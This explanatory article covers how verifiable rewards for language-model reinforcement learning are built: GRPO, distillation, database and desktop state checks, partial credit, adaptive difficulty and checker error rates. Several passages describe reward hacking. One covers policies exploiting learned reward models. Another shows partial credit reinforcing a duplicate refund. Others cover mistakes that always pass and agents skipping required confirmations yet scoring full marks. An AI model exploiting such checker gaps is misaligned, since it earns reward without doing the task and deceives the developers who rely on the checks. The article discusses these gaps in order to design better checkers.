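# How verifiable rewards for language models are built, and how far they resist copying from model outputs

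## Rewards, checks and learning from another model's outputs

A verifiable reward is a score that a program gives a language model during training after checking a fact, such as whether a final number equals the known answer, whether code passes its tests, or whether a customer's order in a database now has the right status. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to do what scored well. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), much of the recent progress in language models' reasoning comes from this kind of training, which works where an exact checker exists.

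Anyone with access to a model can collect its outputs and train another model on them. Developers who have spent heavily on tasks and checkers therefore want to know how much of what their model learned from the reward can be copied this way.

### Policies, rollouts and what training maximises

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one token according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions based on the situation so far. Here the policy is the model in training, and its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers written together as θ, determine the probabilities. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities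 of all its tokens.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the last action. For a maths problem, it is a single stretch of text ending in an answer. For an agent, meaning a model that can call software tools, it is a sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. The environment is the software the agent acts in, such as a code repository, a shop's database or a desktop. The environment state is what the environment contains at a given moment, such as files, records, settings and running processes. Because the model's tokens are sampled at random, two rollouts from the same prompt usually differ, and one may succeed where the other fails.

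At the end a program called the checker inspects the answer or the state and returns the reward R(x, y), often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training looks for the parameters that make the expected reward as large as possible. For a single prompt, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, write the objective as

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ], with y drawn from π(· | x)

and the full objective averages this over all the prompts in the training set. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is simply the probability that the policy passes. The easily missed part is where y comes from. The policy itself writes it, so the model learns from its own attempts, including attempts that no person would have written, and the training material changes as the model does.

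A pass/fail verdict has no slope that an optimiser could follow, and the checker is an ordinary program. The way round this is a standard identity from the theory of policy gradients:

gradient of J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) × gradient of log π(y | x) ]

Training requires differentiating only the model's own log-probability. The checker returns a number that determines how strongly the update affects that rollout. Since the checker itself doesn't need to be differentiated, it can be a text comparison, a compiler or a database query. The number is also the only information the model receives from the checker.

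### Opinion, answer key, environment state

Many tasks have no fact to check a response against. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a prompt asking for an explanation of opportunity cost. To score the response, a person or model has to judge its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. Developers then rely on opinion, which at the scale of training is mostly a model's. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a set-up in which a judge model (a language model used as a grader) receives the question, the response and one criterion from a rubric, then generates "True" or "False". The response earns the weight attached to that criterion if the output is "True", and nothing otherwise.

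A judge model's score is one model's assessment of another model's text, even though it looks as precise as any other number. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* lists the known problems with judge models: they are badly overconfident, their verdicts change with the order of the options, and a single token can cause a wrong verdict.

Scoring against an answer key doesn't depend on opinion. Another of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the result in a box. A short pattern-matching program extracts the contents of the box and returns 1 if they match 77. The working doesn't affect the score, so an answer reached through two errors that cancel out gets full marks. Code can be checked in a similar way. Many different functions correctly return the n-th Fibonacci number, so the checker ignores how the function is written, runs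 it, and compares its results for 0, 1 and 10 with 0, 1 and 55.

The remaining source is the environment state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) builds customer-service tasks around the databases of an invented shop and an invented airline. In one task, a simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent can access the database only by calling tools, such as one that files a return for a given order, item and payment method.

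When the conversation ends, the checker compares the database with the single correct final version. The agent passes this part only if it has filed the return of that bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card, and has changed nothing else. The checker also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, which serve as a small answer key. The reward is the product of the two results, so an agent that courteously announces the return but never calls the tool earns 0, while a clumsy conversation still earns 1 if it leaves the right records and mentions both amounts.

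The reward checks the end state because many different sequences of actions can be correct as long as they lead to the target state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) makes this point and notes that such a check ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. An agent that files the return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's rules but can still receive the full reward.

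τ-bench is a test of finished agents, but developers now train on checks of the same kind. *Learning What to Change* (2026) uses deterministic state verification in the training of tutoring agents. In practice the sources also mix. *EnvFactory* (2026) adds together a comparison of final databases and a score for how well the agent's tool calls match a reference sequence, then subtracts a penalty for length. *Agent World Model* (2026) inspects the database before and after the agent acts but leaves the final verdict to a judge model, because its synthetic environments sometimes time out or fail to record a change.

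From here on, a reward is verifiable if a checker computes it from a testable fact. This includes rewards based on answer keys, unit tests and state checks. A state-checked reward depends on the state of the environment after the rollout, regardless of what the model wrote about its own work. Other authors classify rewards differently. For example, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) separates learned reward models from judge models and puts all rule-based checks in one group. The distinction between answer keys and state checks matters more for copying, because someone reading the output can work out whether a boxed 77 is right but can't see the shop's database, which the state check reads.

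### Where the name comes from

The term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, a network trained on preferences scores the model's responses. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced that network with a verification function. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned none, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Their roughly 30,000 prompts came from school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), and instructions with constraints that a program can test.

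Accuracy on GSM8K rose modestly in the version with 8 billion parameters, from 84.3% to 87.6%. It stayed at 93.5% in the version with 70 billion, which was probably already close to the ceiling. In a side experiment, Lambert and colleagues added the preference network's scores to the verified ones, which made the results noisier and lowered GSM8K accuracy.

Lambert recalls in his book that the group first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The later name covers more cases, since a checker can accept many correct programs where no single true answer exists. Lambert does not claim the idea is very new. He calls updating a model according to whether its answer is correct "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning", and several groups had trained language models on answer correctness from 2022 onwards.

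The method became famous in January 2025 through a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a base model that had only learned to continue text. Without the usual stage of training on example answers, they trained it using only rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The score of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a well-known high-school mathematics competition. Lambert also counts OpenAI's earlier o1 among the first successes of this kind of training, but DeepSeek published its recipe and released the models, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* credits R1 with popularising RLVR.

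Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies engage in reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. They still trained the final R1 model against learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement learning stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

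### From passes and fails to an update

The algorithm behind R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had introduced it a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), at that time with a learned reward model doing the scoring. Its purpose was to save computation. The method most developers used before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, so that the update can respond to whether a rollout did better or worse than expected. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and takes the group's own average as the expectation. Each rollout i then gets an advantage:

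Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take 8 rollouts of which 3 pass. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. The three passes lie 0.625 above it and the five fails 0.375 below it, so the variance is (3 × 0.625² + 5 × 0.375²) / 8 = 0.234, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.484. A pass gets 0.625 / 0.484, about +1.29. A fail gets −0.375 / 0.484, about −0.77. The three positive advantages and the five negative ones cancel exactly. (Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 when it computes the variance arrives at +1.21 and −0.72; the choice makes little difference to training.)

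With pass/fail rewards the formula collapses further. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives that a pass is worth √((1 − p)/p) and a fail −√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group that passed. Nothing else enters. The 10 points of Tülu 3 would give the same advantages as 1 point, because the scale of the reward cancels. For groups of 8:

| Passes | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
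|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

A rare success or a rare failure in a group has a large effect on the update. When every rollout passes or every rollout fails, each reward equals the mean, so the formula divides zero by zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one pass and at least one fail. A task is thus useful for training only while the current policy solves it sometimes but not always.

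The update raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in a rollout with a negative one. All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so if a long solution fails because of one mistake near the end, the update makes its good early steps less likely too. Only averaging over many rollouts shows which steps tend to accompany success. The full GRPO objective also limits how much it rewards changing a token's probability in a single update, and it penalizes moving away from a reference model. R1-Zero's training generated 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps, which suggests that generating rollouts takes much of the compute.

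### Learning from a teacher's text

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on data that another model, the teacher, has produced. The version that concerns anyone who holds only outputs goes back to work on machine translation. Kim and Rush set out the procedure in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016): train a teacher, run it over the training inputs and keep what it writes, then train the student on those texts as if they were correct answers. That last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict given texts token by token. For a prompt x and a teacher's text y, the loss to minimise is

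L(θ) = − log π(y | x), with y written by the teacher

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.8, it adds 0.22. Fine-tuning therefore lowers the loss only by making the teacher's text more probable. In the RLVR objective, J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ], the policy generates y itself and R scores it, so training raises the probability of outputs that pass the check.

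*DeepSeekMath* describes both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO as updates along the gradient of log π(y | x), multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the texts come from a fixed set and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the texts come from the current policy and the coefficient is essentially the advantage, which can be negative. Supervised fine-tuning therefore trains a student to copy a teacher's wrong answers as strongly as the right ones, unless someone has filtered the data, and never pushes it away from any text.

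Both differences seem to matter. Shao and colleagues compared several methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One method sampled solutions from the starting model and fine-tuned on the correct ones. Sampling from the current policy instead gave clearly better results later in training. GRPO, which also penalises bad solutions, did better still. But the comparison is only weak evidence about copying from a stronger model, because all the solutions came from the starting model or later versions of it. A strong teacher can supply correct solutions that the student would rarely find by itself, and a student that never finds a correct solution gets no signal from GRPO.

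In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to grade each token. This gives far denser guidance than one number per rollout. Someone who has only collected a teacher's outputs cannot use it, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Chen and colleagues also point out that bringing the student closer to the teacher does not guarantee a higher reward, since the two may differ in style, formatting or length as well as in skill. Their method, which needs a checker as well as a teacher, weights each token's guidance by its predicted effect on the reward. With it, a student with 1.7 billion parameters scored an average of 6.5 percentage points higher across six mathematics benchmarks than with the strongest competing method, using the same number of generated responses.

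### Hidden rewards and copied abilities

If a competitor collects a million transcripts from a deployed version of the shop agent, it gets the agent's messages and perhaps its tool calls, but not the goal databases, the checker's code, the failed rollouts from training or the share of each group that passed. One claim about copying is therefore that nobody can recover the reward from a model's outputs, and this is often true for state-checked rewards. An engineer who understands how the shop works could still write a similar checker, but that would be a new reward, and building it would take more than the transcripts.

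The other claim, that nobody can copy the trained ability from the outputs, does not follow from the first. The fine-tuning loss does not contain R, so a student can lower it without the checker. Guo and colleagues trained smaller models on the outputs of their own model, R1, and report that these reason better than the original instruction-tuned versions. Even if the reward stayed hidden, only tests on tasks can show how much of the ability such a student has acquired and how much it only imitates the teacher's manner.

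## Writing a reward that reads the environment's state

When an agent issues a refund, a few fields in a database change, and a program can check those fields. Building a reward on that check takes eight steps. The developer sets the starting state, writes the instruction, specifies the required end state and lists what must not change. Then the model acts, and the developer's software freezes the environment, runs the checker where the model can't access it, and resets the environment for the next rollout. Carelessness at any step can cause a wrong rollout to pass or a correct one to fail.

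### One refund, from snapshot to reset

An invented shop has a database with tables for customers, orders and refunds, plus a log that gains a line with every tool call. One customer, Ana Ruiz, has two delivered orders: order 1042, a lamp for €38.50, and order 1057, another lamp for €42. Neither has a refund yet. The developer saves a copy of this database, the snapshot, and every rollout starts from it. The example includes a second lamp because the agent could hardly pick the wrong order if Ana had only one.

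The instruction reads: "Ana Ruiz's lamp from order 1042 arrived cracked. Refund that order in full to the card she paid with." It must specify everything the checker will test. Without the words about the card, an agent that refunded the money as store credit would have followed the instruction and still scored 0. Yao and colleagues faced this problem when they built τ-bench, because a simulated customer with no stated payment method may choose differently from run to run, so that equally correct conversations leave the database in different states. They wrote a first instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and rewrote the instruction, repeating this until they found no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and examined all those with few or no successes.

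Next come the required end state and the list of what must not change. For the refund, the checker returns 1 only if three conditions hold:

- Order 1042 has exactly one refund.
- A refund of €38.50 for order 1042 exists, and it goes to the card Ana paid with.
- Outside the refunds of order 1042, the status of that order and the tool log, every record matches the snapshot.

Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, a benchmark of 300 tasks on desktops, phones and the web, write this kind of reward as R(τ) = g(s_T). Here τ is the whole rollout, s_T is the state of the environment at its end, and g is the checker. The agent's messages are part of τ but not of s_T, so they can't affect the score. Four rollouts of the refund task show the effect:

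| What the agent did | Refunds of order 1042 | Other changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order, refunded €38.50 to the card, replied "Done" | One | None | 1 |
| Replied "refund issued" without calling a tool | None | None | 0 |
| Called the refund tool, overlooked the confirmation, called it again | Two | None | 0 |
| Refunded €38.50 to the card, then marked order 1057 as returned | One | Order 1057 | 0 |

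A checker that only searched for a refund of order 1042 would have given full marks to the last two rollouts as well. Agents made similar mistakes in OS-Omni. In its mock banking app, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In its travel app, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and one of the requested trips was missing. A checker that only counted bookings would have passed that run.

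The rollout ends when the agent says it has finished or reaches its step limit. The developer's software then cuts off the agent's access, waits for pending writes to finish and copies the database. Without this freeze, a background job could add or remove a record while the checker is running. The checker reads the copy from a machine or account that the agent can't use, and the expected values appear nowhere in the shop. Similarly, in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, the agent works inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and when it stops, the system copies the relevant files to the host computer and evaluates them there.

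The developer must also reset the environment between rollouts. Otherwise, the next rollout would begin with order 1042 already refunded, and an agent that did nothing would earn the full reward. GRPO compares several rollouts of the same task, so each needs its own fresh copy of the starting state. *Agent World Model* runs 1,024 environment copies at every training step. A copy of a small database is one file, but whole computers are harder to copy or reset. Shen and colleagues revert a virtual machine to a snapshot on Linux, clone a baseline machine for macOS and clone a simulated phone for iOS. Xie and colleagues start from a shared snapshot, then download the task's files and open its programs, because storing separate snapshots would take gigabytes per task.

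Sometimes the environment breaks, for example when a tool times out. A reward of 0 would then make the agent's actions less likely even though they may have been right. *Agent World Model* therefore has a separate verdict for environment errors, and Shen and colleagues report such runs separately from the agents' failures. In training, dropping the rollout is safer than scoring it.

### Tests, databases and desktops

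For programming tasks, the state is a repository of code and the checker runs that code. This approach comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that pairs real bug reports from open-source Python projects with the developers' fixes. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how its successor, SWE-rebench, automates the process. It starts from about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Filters keep the accepted ones that resolve a well-described problem and add or modify tests. A language model works out how to install each project, and a program runs the tests with and without the developers' fix. A task is kept only if at least one test fails before the fix, all such tests pass after it, and every test that passed before still passes. That leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the initial pull requests.

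The tests that must turn from fail to pass describe the required end state, like the conditions on Ana's refund. The tests that must keep passing stand in for "nothing else altered", but they are less thorough than a database comparison. A program can compare every record in a shop with a snapshot, while old tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to test, so the checker misses any damage elsewhere. The checker also doesn't assess the style of the code, and some tests are themselves faulty.

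The tests also sit in the repository that the agent edits, so the agent may learn from them what the fix has to do. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba, describes training tasks that leave out the test files that trigger the bug and give the agent a plain-language description instead. A second agent removes ambiguous tasks and tests that don't match the description.

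Few pull requests survive the filters, so developers also create bugs deliberately. Kourabi and Patel report that SWE-smith breaks working repositories, for instance by asking a model to insert a subtle error, swapping the two branches of an if-statement or undoing a past fix. SWE-smith keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail. Kourabi and Patel also report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

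τ-bench compares whole databases. Its annotators don't write the final database by hand. They list the correct write actions, such as one return with its order, item and card, and because every tool in τ-bench is deterministic, a program can replay the list on a fresh copy to produce the goal. The comparison covers every record and ignores lookups, and it works only because each of the 165 tasks has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues say openly that they accepted slow annotation in exchange for fast and faithful scoring. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) keeps the exact match in a newer benchmark of 1,000 tasks across ten domains, where the agent first generates a screen on which the user enters the details.

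Checking the final database can't detect a skipped confirmation, a gap that Yao and colleagues acknowledge in τ-bench. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of small web-browsing models from Microsoft, supplements its state check with a process check on whether the agent consulted the user before an irreversible step when it lacked permission or information. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the customer can also act on the system, as people do during technical support, *MUA-RL* (2025) explains. The correct end state may then be partly the customer's work, and comparing databases can't separate the customer's contribution from the agent's.

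Desktop programs seldom keep everything in one database, so OSWorld gives each of its 369 tasks its own script. The scripts draw on 134 evaluation functions. To check whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, the script fetches the browser's cookie file from the virtual machine and searches it. For a task that involves making a spreadsheet, the script opens the file and checks its contents. Xie and colleagues needed reverse-engineering tools to decrypt account settings from the mail program Thunderbird. For answers that change over time, such as a researcher's citation count, the script collects the current value from the web when grading. OSWorld also includes impossible tasks, where the agent earns its reward by declaring failure, so the score on those tasks depends on what the agent claims.

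Scripts of this kind check only the state they fetch, and their developers must decide what counts as state. OSWorld can save open files before it grades, so an agent that forgot to save may still pass. Shen and colleagues grade only what has been saved or committed, and they list as a common failure a change that appears on the screen but was never saved to disk. They also avoided much of the reverse engineering by writing 18 applications of their own, including a shop, a bank and a travel agency. Developers can read and reset the database of a home-made bank, which they couldn't do with a real bank's. Of the 300 tasks, 180 use these applications.

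AppWorld lies between the single goal database and the script for each program. *ProST* (2025) describes it as a simulation of nine everyday applications, including a shop, a payment service and a mailbox, with 750 tasks that take an average of 9.8 API calls. The agent writes code to make these calls, and the final database must then satisfy several hand-written assertions. According to *When Interfaces Speak*, some assertions test whether the agent completed the task and others whether it caused unintended changes. Unlike exact comparison, assertions can accept any number of correct end states, but they miss wrong values in fields they don't cover.

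The benchmarks are small because people wrote them by hand. Training needs far more tasks, so in 2025 and 2026 developers moved to generating the environments as well. *EnvSched* (2026) counts 85 environments with 953 tasks in EnvFactory, and 191 environments with about 7,000 scenarios in EnvScaler, which generates starting states and end-state checks programmatically. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that automatically turns a specification into a database and matching tools. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) generates 500 websites in six fields, from shops to government services, and holds back 75 of them for the final test so that no page template or task constraint from training reappears there.

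*Agent World Model* is larger still, with 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks. It starts from a short scenario, such as an online shop, and has a language model write ten user tasks for it. The model then designs a database in which all ten are possible, fills it with sample records, writes the tools and finally writes the checking code. If a piece of code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. The average environment has 18.5 tables and 35 tools, and generating a hundred samples costs about $57, whereas Kourabi and Patel put the price of a hand-built copy of a website at about $20,000. However, the pipeline tolerates errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage, which helps explain why it relies on a judge model.

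### Partial credit and harmless differences

The refund checker gives either full reward or none, which seems fine for a task with three conditions. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, has tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and an agent can do nearly everything right but forget a final check. The benchmark therefore divides each task into checkpoints, 27 on average, and tests the final state against all of them, regardless of the order in which the agent met them. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available points.

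In training, partial credit matters when no rollout in a group succeeds. All-or-nothing scoring gives every rollout 0, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Partial credit gives better failures higher scores, so the policy can move towards them. This helps only if those failures are steps on the way to success.

Ana's refund shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each of the three conditions earns a third of a point. The agent that only announced a refund gets 1/3, because no other record changed. The agent that refunded twice gets 2/3, because a refund with the right amount and card exists and no other record changed. In a group of eight where seven agents only announced a refund and one refunded twice, GRPO cancels the scale of the rewards and gives the double refund an advantage of +2.65. Training would therefore reinforce it as strongly as a single correct rollout among seven failures.

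One remedy is to give points only for progress and to let serious errors cancel them. The developer could award half a point for a refund with the right amount and card and half for the correct order status, then multiply the sum by 0 if there is a duplicate refund or anything else has changed. Another is to give little reward for partly correct results. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) does this for a task in which the model sorts a list of numbers. If x of the N positions are correct, the reward is (x/N)¹⁰. A list with 18 of 20 positions correct earns 0.35, and one with 10 of 20 earns 0.001. But even small rewards can determine the direction of an update when all the other rewards in the group are zero.

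Developers also have to choose how many end states to accept. If Ana had paid half by card and half with a voucher, several refunds might be reasonable. The developer can tighten the instruction until only one remains, as Yao and colleagues do, or write a checker that accepts all of them. Tightening it makes checking easy but the tasks less realistic, because real requests often leave things open. For some problems, the rules alone define a correct answer. Zeng and colleagues check a Sudoku by testing that every row, column and box contains each number once, so they need no stored solution and every valid grid passes.

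Exact comparison would reject correct refunds over differences that don't matter. Two correct refunds have different timestamps and perhaps different record numbers, and the log grows with every lookup. The refund checker therefore has a short list of places where changes are allowed. The opposite method is to test only invariants, which are statements that must hold in every acceptable end state. This method allows harmless differences, but it also misses any error its author forgot to test for. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a checker that looks only at the stops along the way would pass a driving route.

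For a well-defined change such as a refund, a full comparison with a list of exceptions is the better choice, because the agent then loses its reward by default if it causes an unforeseen side effect. The developer may have to extend the list a few times when correct rollouts fail, which is annoying, but those failures are visible. If an invariant is missing, bad behaviour is rewarded with no visible error.

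This method stops working when there are too many acceptable changes to list. Awadallah and colleagues have a program list every database row that changed during a rollout, then ask a judge model whether those changes match the task "and nothing else". They use the verdict to select rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, where a wrong verdict adds one bad example. In reinforcement learning, training would push the policy to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Agent World Model* does use a judge in reinforcement learning, on the ground that code alone would have to define success perfectly and detect it reliably from the state. In *OSWorld 2.0*, a judge contributes only 11.5% of the total score. It assesses things like the tone of an email, and only through yes-or-no checklists.

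### Groups that teach nothing

A correct checker is still useless for training if the policy never passes, or always does. Suppose a policy passes a task with probability p, and its rollouts are independent. The chance that a group of n rollouts all get the same all-or-nothing reward is

(1 − p)ⁿ + pⁿ

where the first term covers groups without a success and the second covers groups without a failure. At a pass rate of 5%, 0.95⁸ = 0.66, so about 66% of groups of 8 contain no success and teach nothing.

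| Pass rate | Groups of 8 without signal | Groups of 16 without signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |

Zeng and colleagues use a common method to keep such groups out of the update. They generate groups, discard those with identical rewards and continue until the batch is full. This takes extra computation. To collect 32 useful groups of 8, a developer needs about 258 rollouts at a pass rate of 50% and about 760 at 5%. Larger groups don't save rollouts, although fewer tasks are discarded because each group is more likely to contain different rewards. At 5%, each useful group of 8 takes about 24 rollouts on average, and each useful group of 16 takes about 29, but the larger group gives a better estimate of the average reward.

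An average pass rate can also hide how many groups are wasted because they give no signal. If a policy always solves 5% of the tasks in a set and never solves the rest, its average is 5%, but no group gives any signal. For the same average, uneven pass rates across tasks can only increase the share of wasted groups.

A task's difficulty depends on the policy, as OS-Omni's results illustrate. Gemini 4 Argon solved 95.8% of its Linux tasks, while the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B solved 1.3% of all tasks. If these figures are close to the true averages, at least about 71% of Gemini's groups of 8 on Linux would be wasted because every rollout passed, and at least about 90% of Qwen's would be wasted because none did. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 66.7% of all tasks, would be much better placed to learn from them. A fixed set of tasks also gets easier as the policy trains, so a set that suits it in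 the first week may teach it little in the third.

### Problems generated at the right difficulty

RLVE, Zeng and colleagues' method, replaces the fixed set of problems with programs that produce new ones at any level of difficulty. In the sorting program, for example, a list has about 3 numbers at level 0 and about 20 at level 20. Each program comes with a text template and a checker. Zeng and colleagues call this package an environment, although the model doesn't change any state in it. The model writes an answer, and the checker scores the text.

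Training starts at level 0 in every package. For each new problem, the program draws a level at random from the current range. It also counts how often the policy succeeds at the highest level. Once it has at least eight problems' worth of rollouts at that level, it raises the highest level by one if the success rate is at least 90%, and restarts the count either way. The range covers at most four levels, so the easiest ones drop out as new ones come in. At a 90% success rate, 43% of groups of 8 would consist entirely of successes, so the threshold moves the policy on while it can still learn from the old level.

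Many of the packages rely on problems that are easier to check than to solve. To make a Sudoku, the program takes a complete valid grid, shuffles it and blanks out some cells. For an integration problem, it generates a random function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The checker differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the original derivative. The program never has to solve a Sudoku or an integral itself, and it can generate as many new problems as are needed for training, so memorising answers helps little.

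Zeng and colleagues first tested whether moving the difficulty range matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and multiplication, with either adaptive difficulty or a fixed range. With only the two easiest levels, the model soon solved every problem, the share of useful groups fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, learning continued, but few problems were of suitable difficulty. Adaptive difficulty kept the share of useful groups highest. A fixed range of 0 to 20 did reasonably well on both tasks, but it had an unfair advantage because the test problems came from the same levels.

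With many packages, a developer can't choose one good difficulty range in advance. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 packages together, the highest level reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 in some packages to 12 in others. Fixed difficulty from 0 to 20 covered all of these levels but still did worse for every model. Increasing the number of packages from 1 to 4, 16 and 256 also improved accuracy on 50 packages that the models had never seen, even though a single package can generate unlimited problems.

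The main experiment used all 400 packages and a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RLVR. About 1,100 more GPU hours with RLVE raised its average over six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points, while 3,600 more hours on the old data raised it by 0.49 points. In a second experiment, on a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, RLVE did about 2 points better than training on DeepMath-103K, a collection of roughly 103,000 mathematics problems that cost about $138,000 to build. The gains are moderate and both models were small, so how much a frontier model would benefit remains unclear.

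RLVE provides no direct evidence about agents that change databases, but its method should carry over to them. A program could generate Ana's shop, choose an order to refund and compute the correct end state at the same time. Higher levels could add similar products, customers with the same name or several refunds in one request. These levels should follow Zeng and colleagues' rule that a policy that can solve the harder problem must also be able to solve the easier one. An agent that can refund three orders correctly can refund one, so increasing the number of refunds satisfies the rule. Longer product descriptions might not make the task harder.

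Writing the generators takes the most work. Zeng and colleagues built all 400 by hand after trying to have frontier models do it. The instructions the models wrote were sometimes ambiguous, their generators didn't reliably produce valid and varied problems, and their checkers couldn't handle every form an answer might take. *Agent World Model* appeared only a few months later and automated the work, but some of the environments it produced were broken.

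## Testing the checker before and during training

A checker can pass bad work (a false pass) or fail good work (a false fail). Published checkers often make both errors, and the two affect training differently.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose the policy truly succeeds in a share p of its rollouts. The checker passes a share f of the wrong rollouts and fails a share n of the correct ones. Rewards of 1 then come from two sources: correct rollouts that pass, p(1 − n), and wrong rollouts that pass, (1 − p)f. The expected reward is their sum:

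E[R] = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − n − f)

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation for a single rollout. The expected reward is f for a wrong rollout and 1 − n for a correct one.

Take a hard task with p = 5%, f = 10% and n = 5%. Correct rollouts contribute 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and wrong ones 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. The expected reward is 0.1425, nearly three times the true pass rate, and two thirds of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. Yet the checker's verdict is right 90% of the time. With n fixed at 5%, the share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong depends heavily on how hard the task is:

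| True pass rate | Wrong share if f = 10% | Wrong share if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 51% |
| 5% | 67% | 17% |
| 20% | 30% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 80% | 3% | 0.3% |

The policy can still learn from such a checker, because a correct rollout passes 95% of the time and a wrong one only 10%. In a large GRPO group where 5% of rollouts are correct, correct rollouts get an average advantage of +2.31 and wrong ones −0.12. Training therefore makes wrong answers rarer, which lowers their share of the rewards.

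This only works if every wrong rollout has the same 10% chance of passing. Any rollout, right or wrong, that passes gets an advantage of +2.45. If one particular mistake always passes, training reinforces that mistake as strongly as correct work.

### Errors that slow learning

A checker's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the rollout is correct. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out that under such errors, the direction of learning in GRPO depends on 1 − n − f, which is the rate at which correct work is rewarded minus the rate at which wrong work is rewarded. If this difference is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, adding errors at different rates, and its accuracy rose, stalled or fell as predicted.

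In their idealised model, any factor above zero leads to the same final accuracy if training continues long enough, but real training runs stop earlier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the results of these experiments at a factor of 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with a clean checker, 16.0 when false fails dominated, and 14.6 when false passes dominated.

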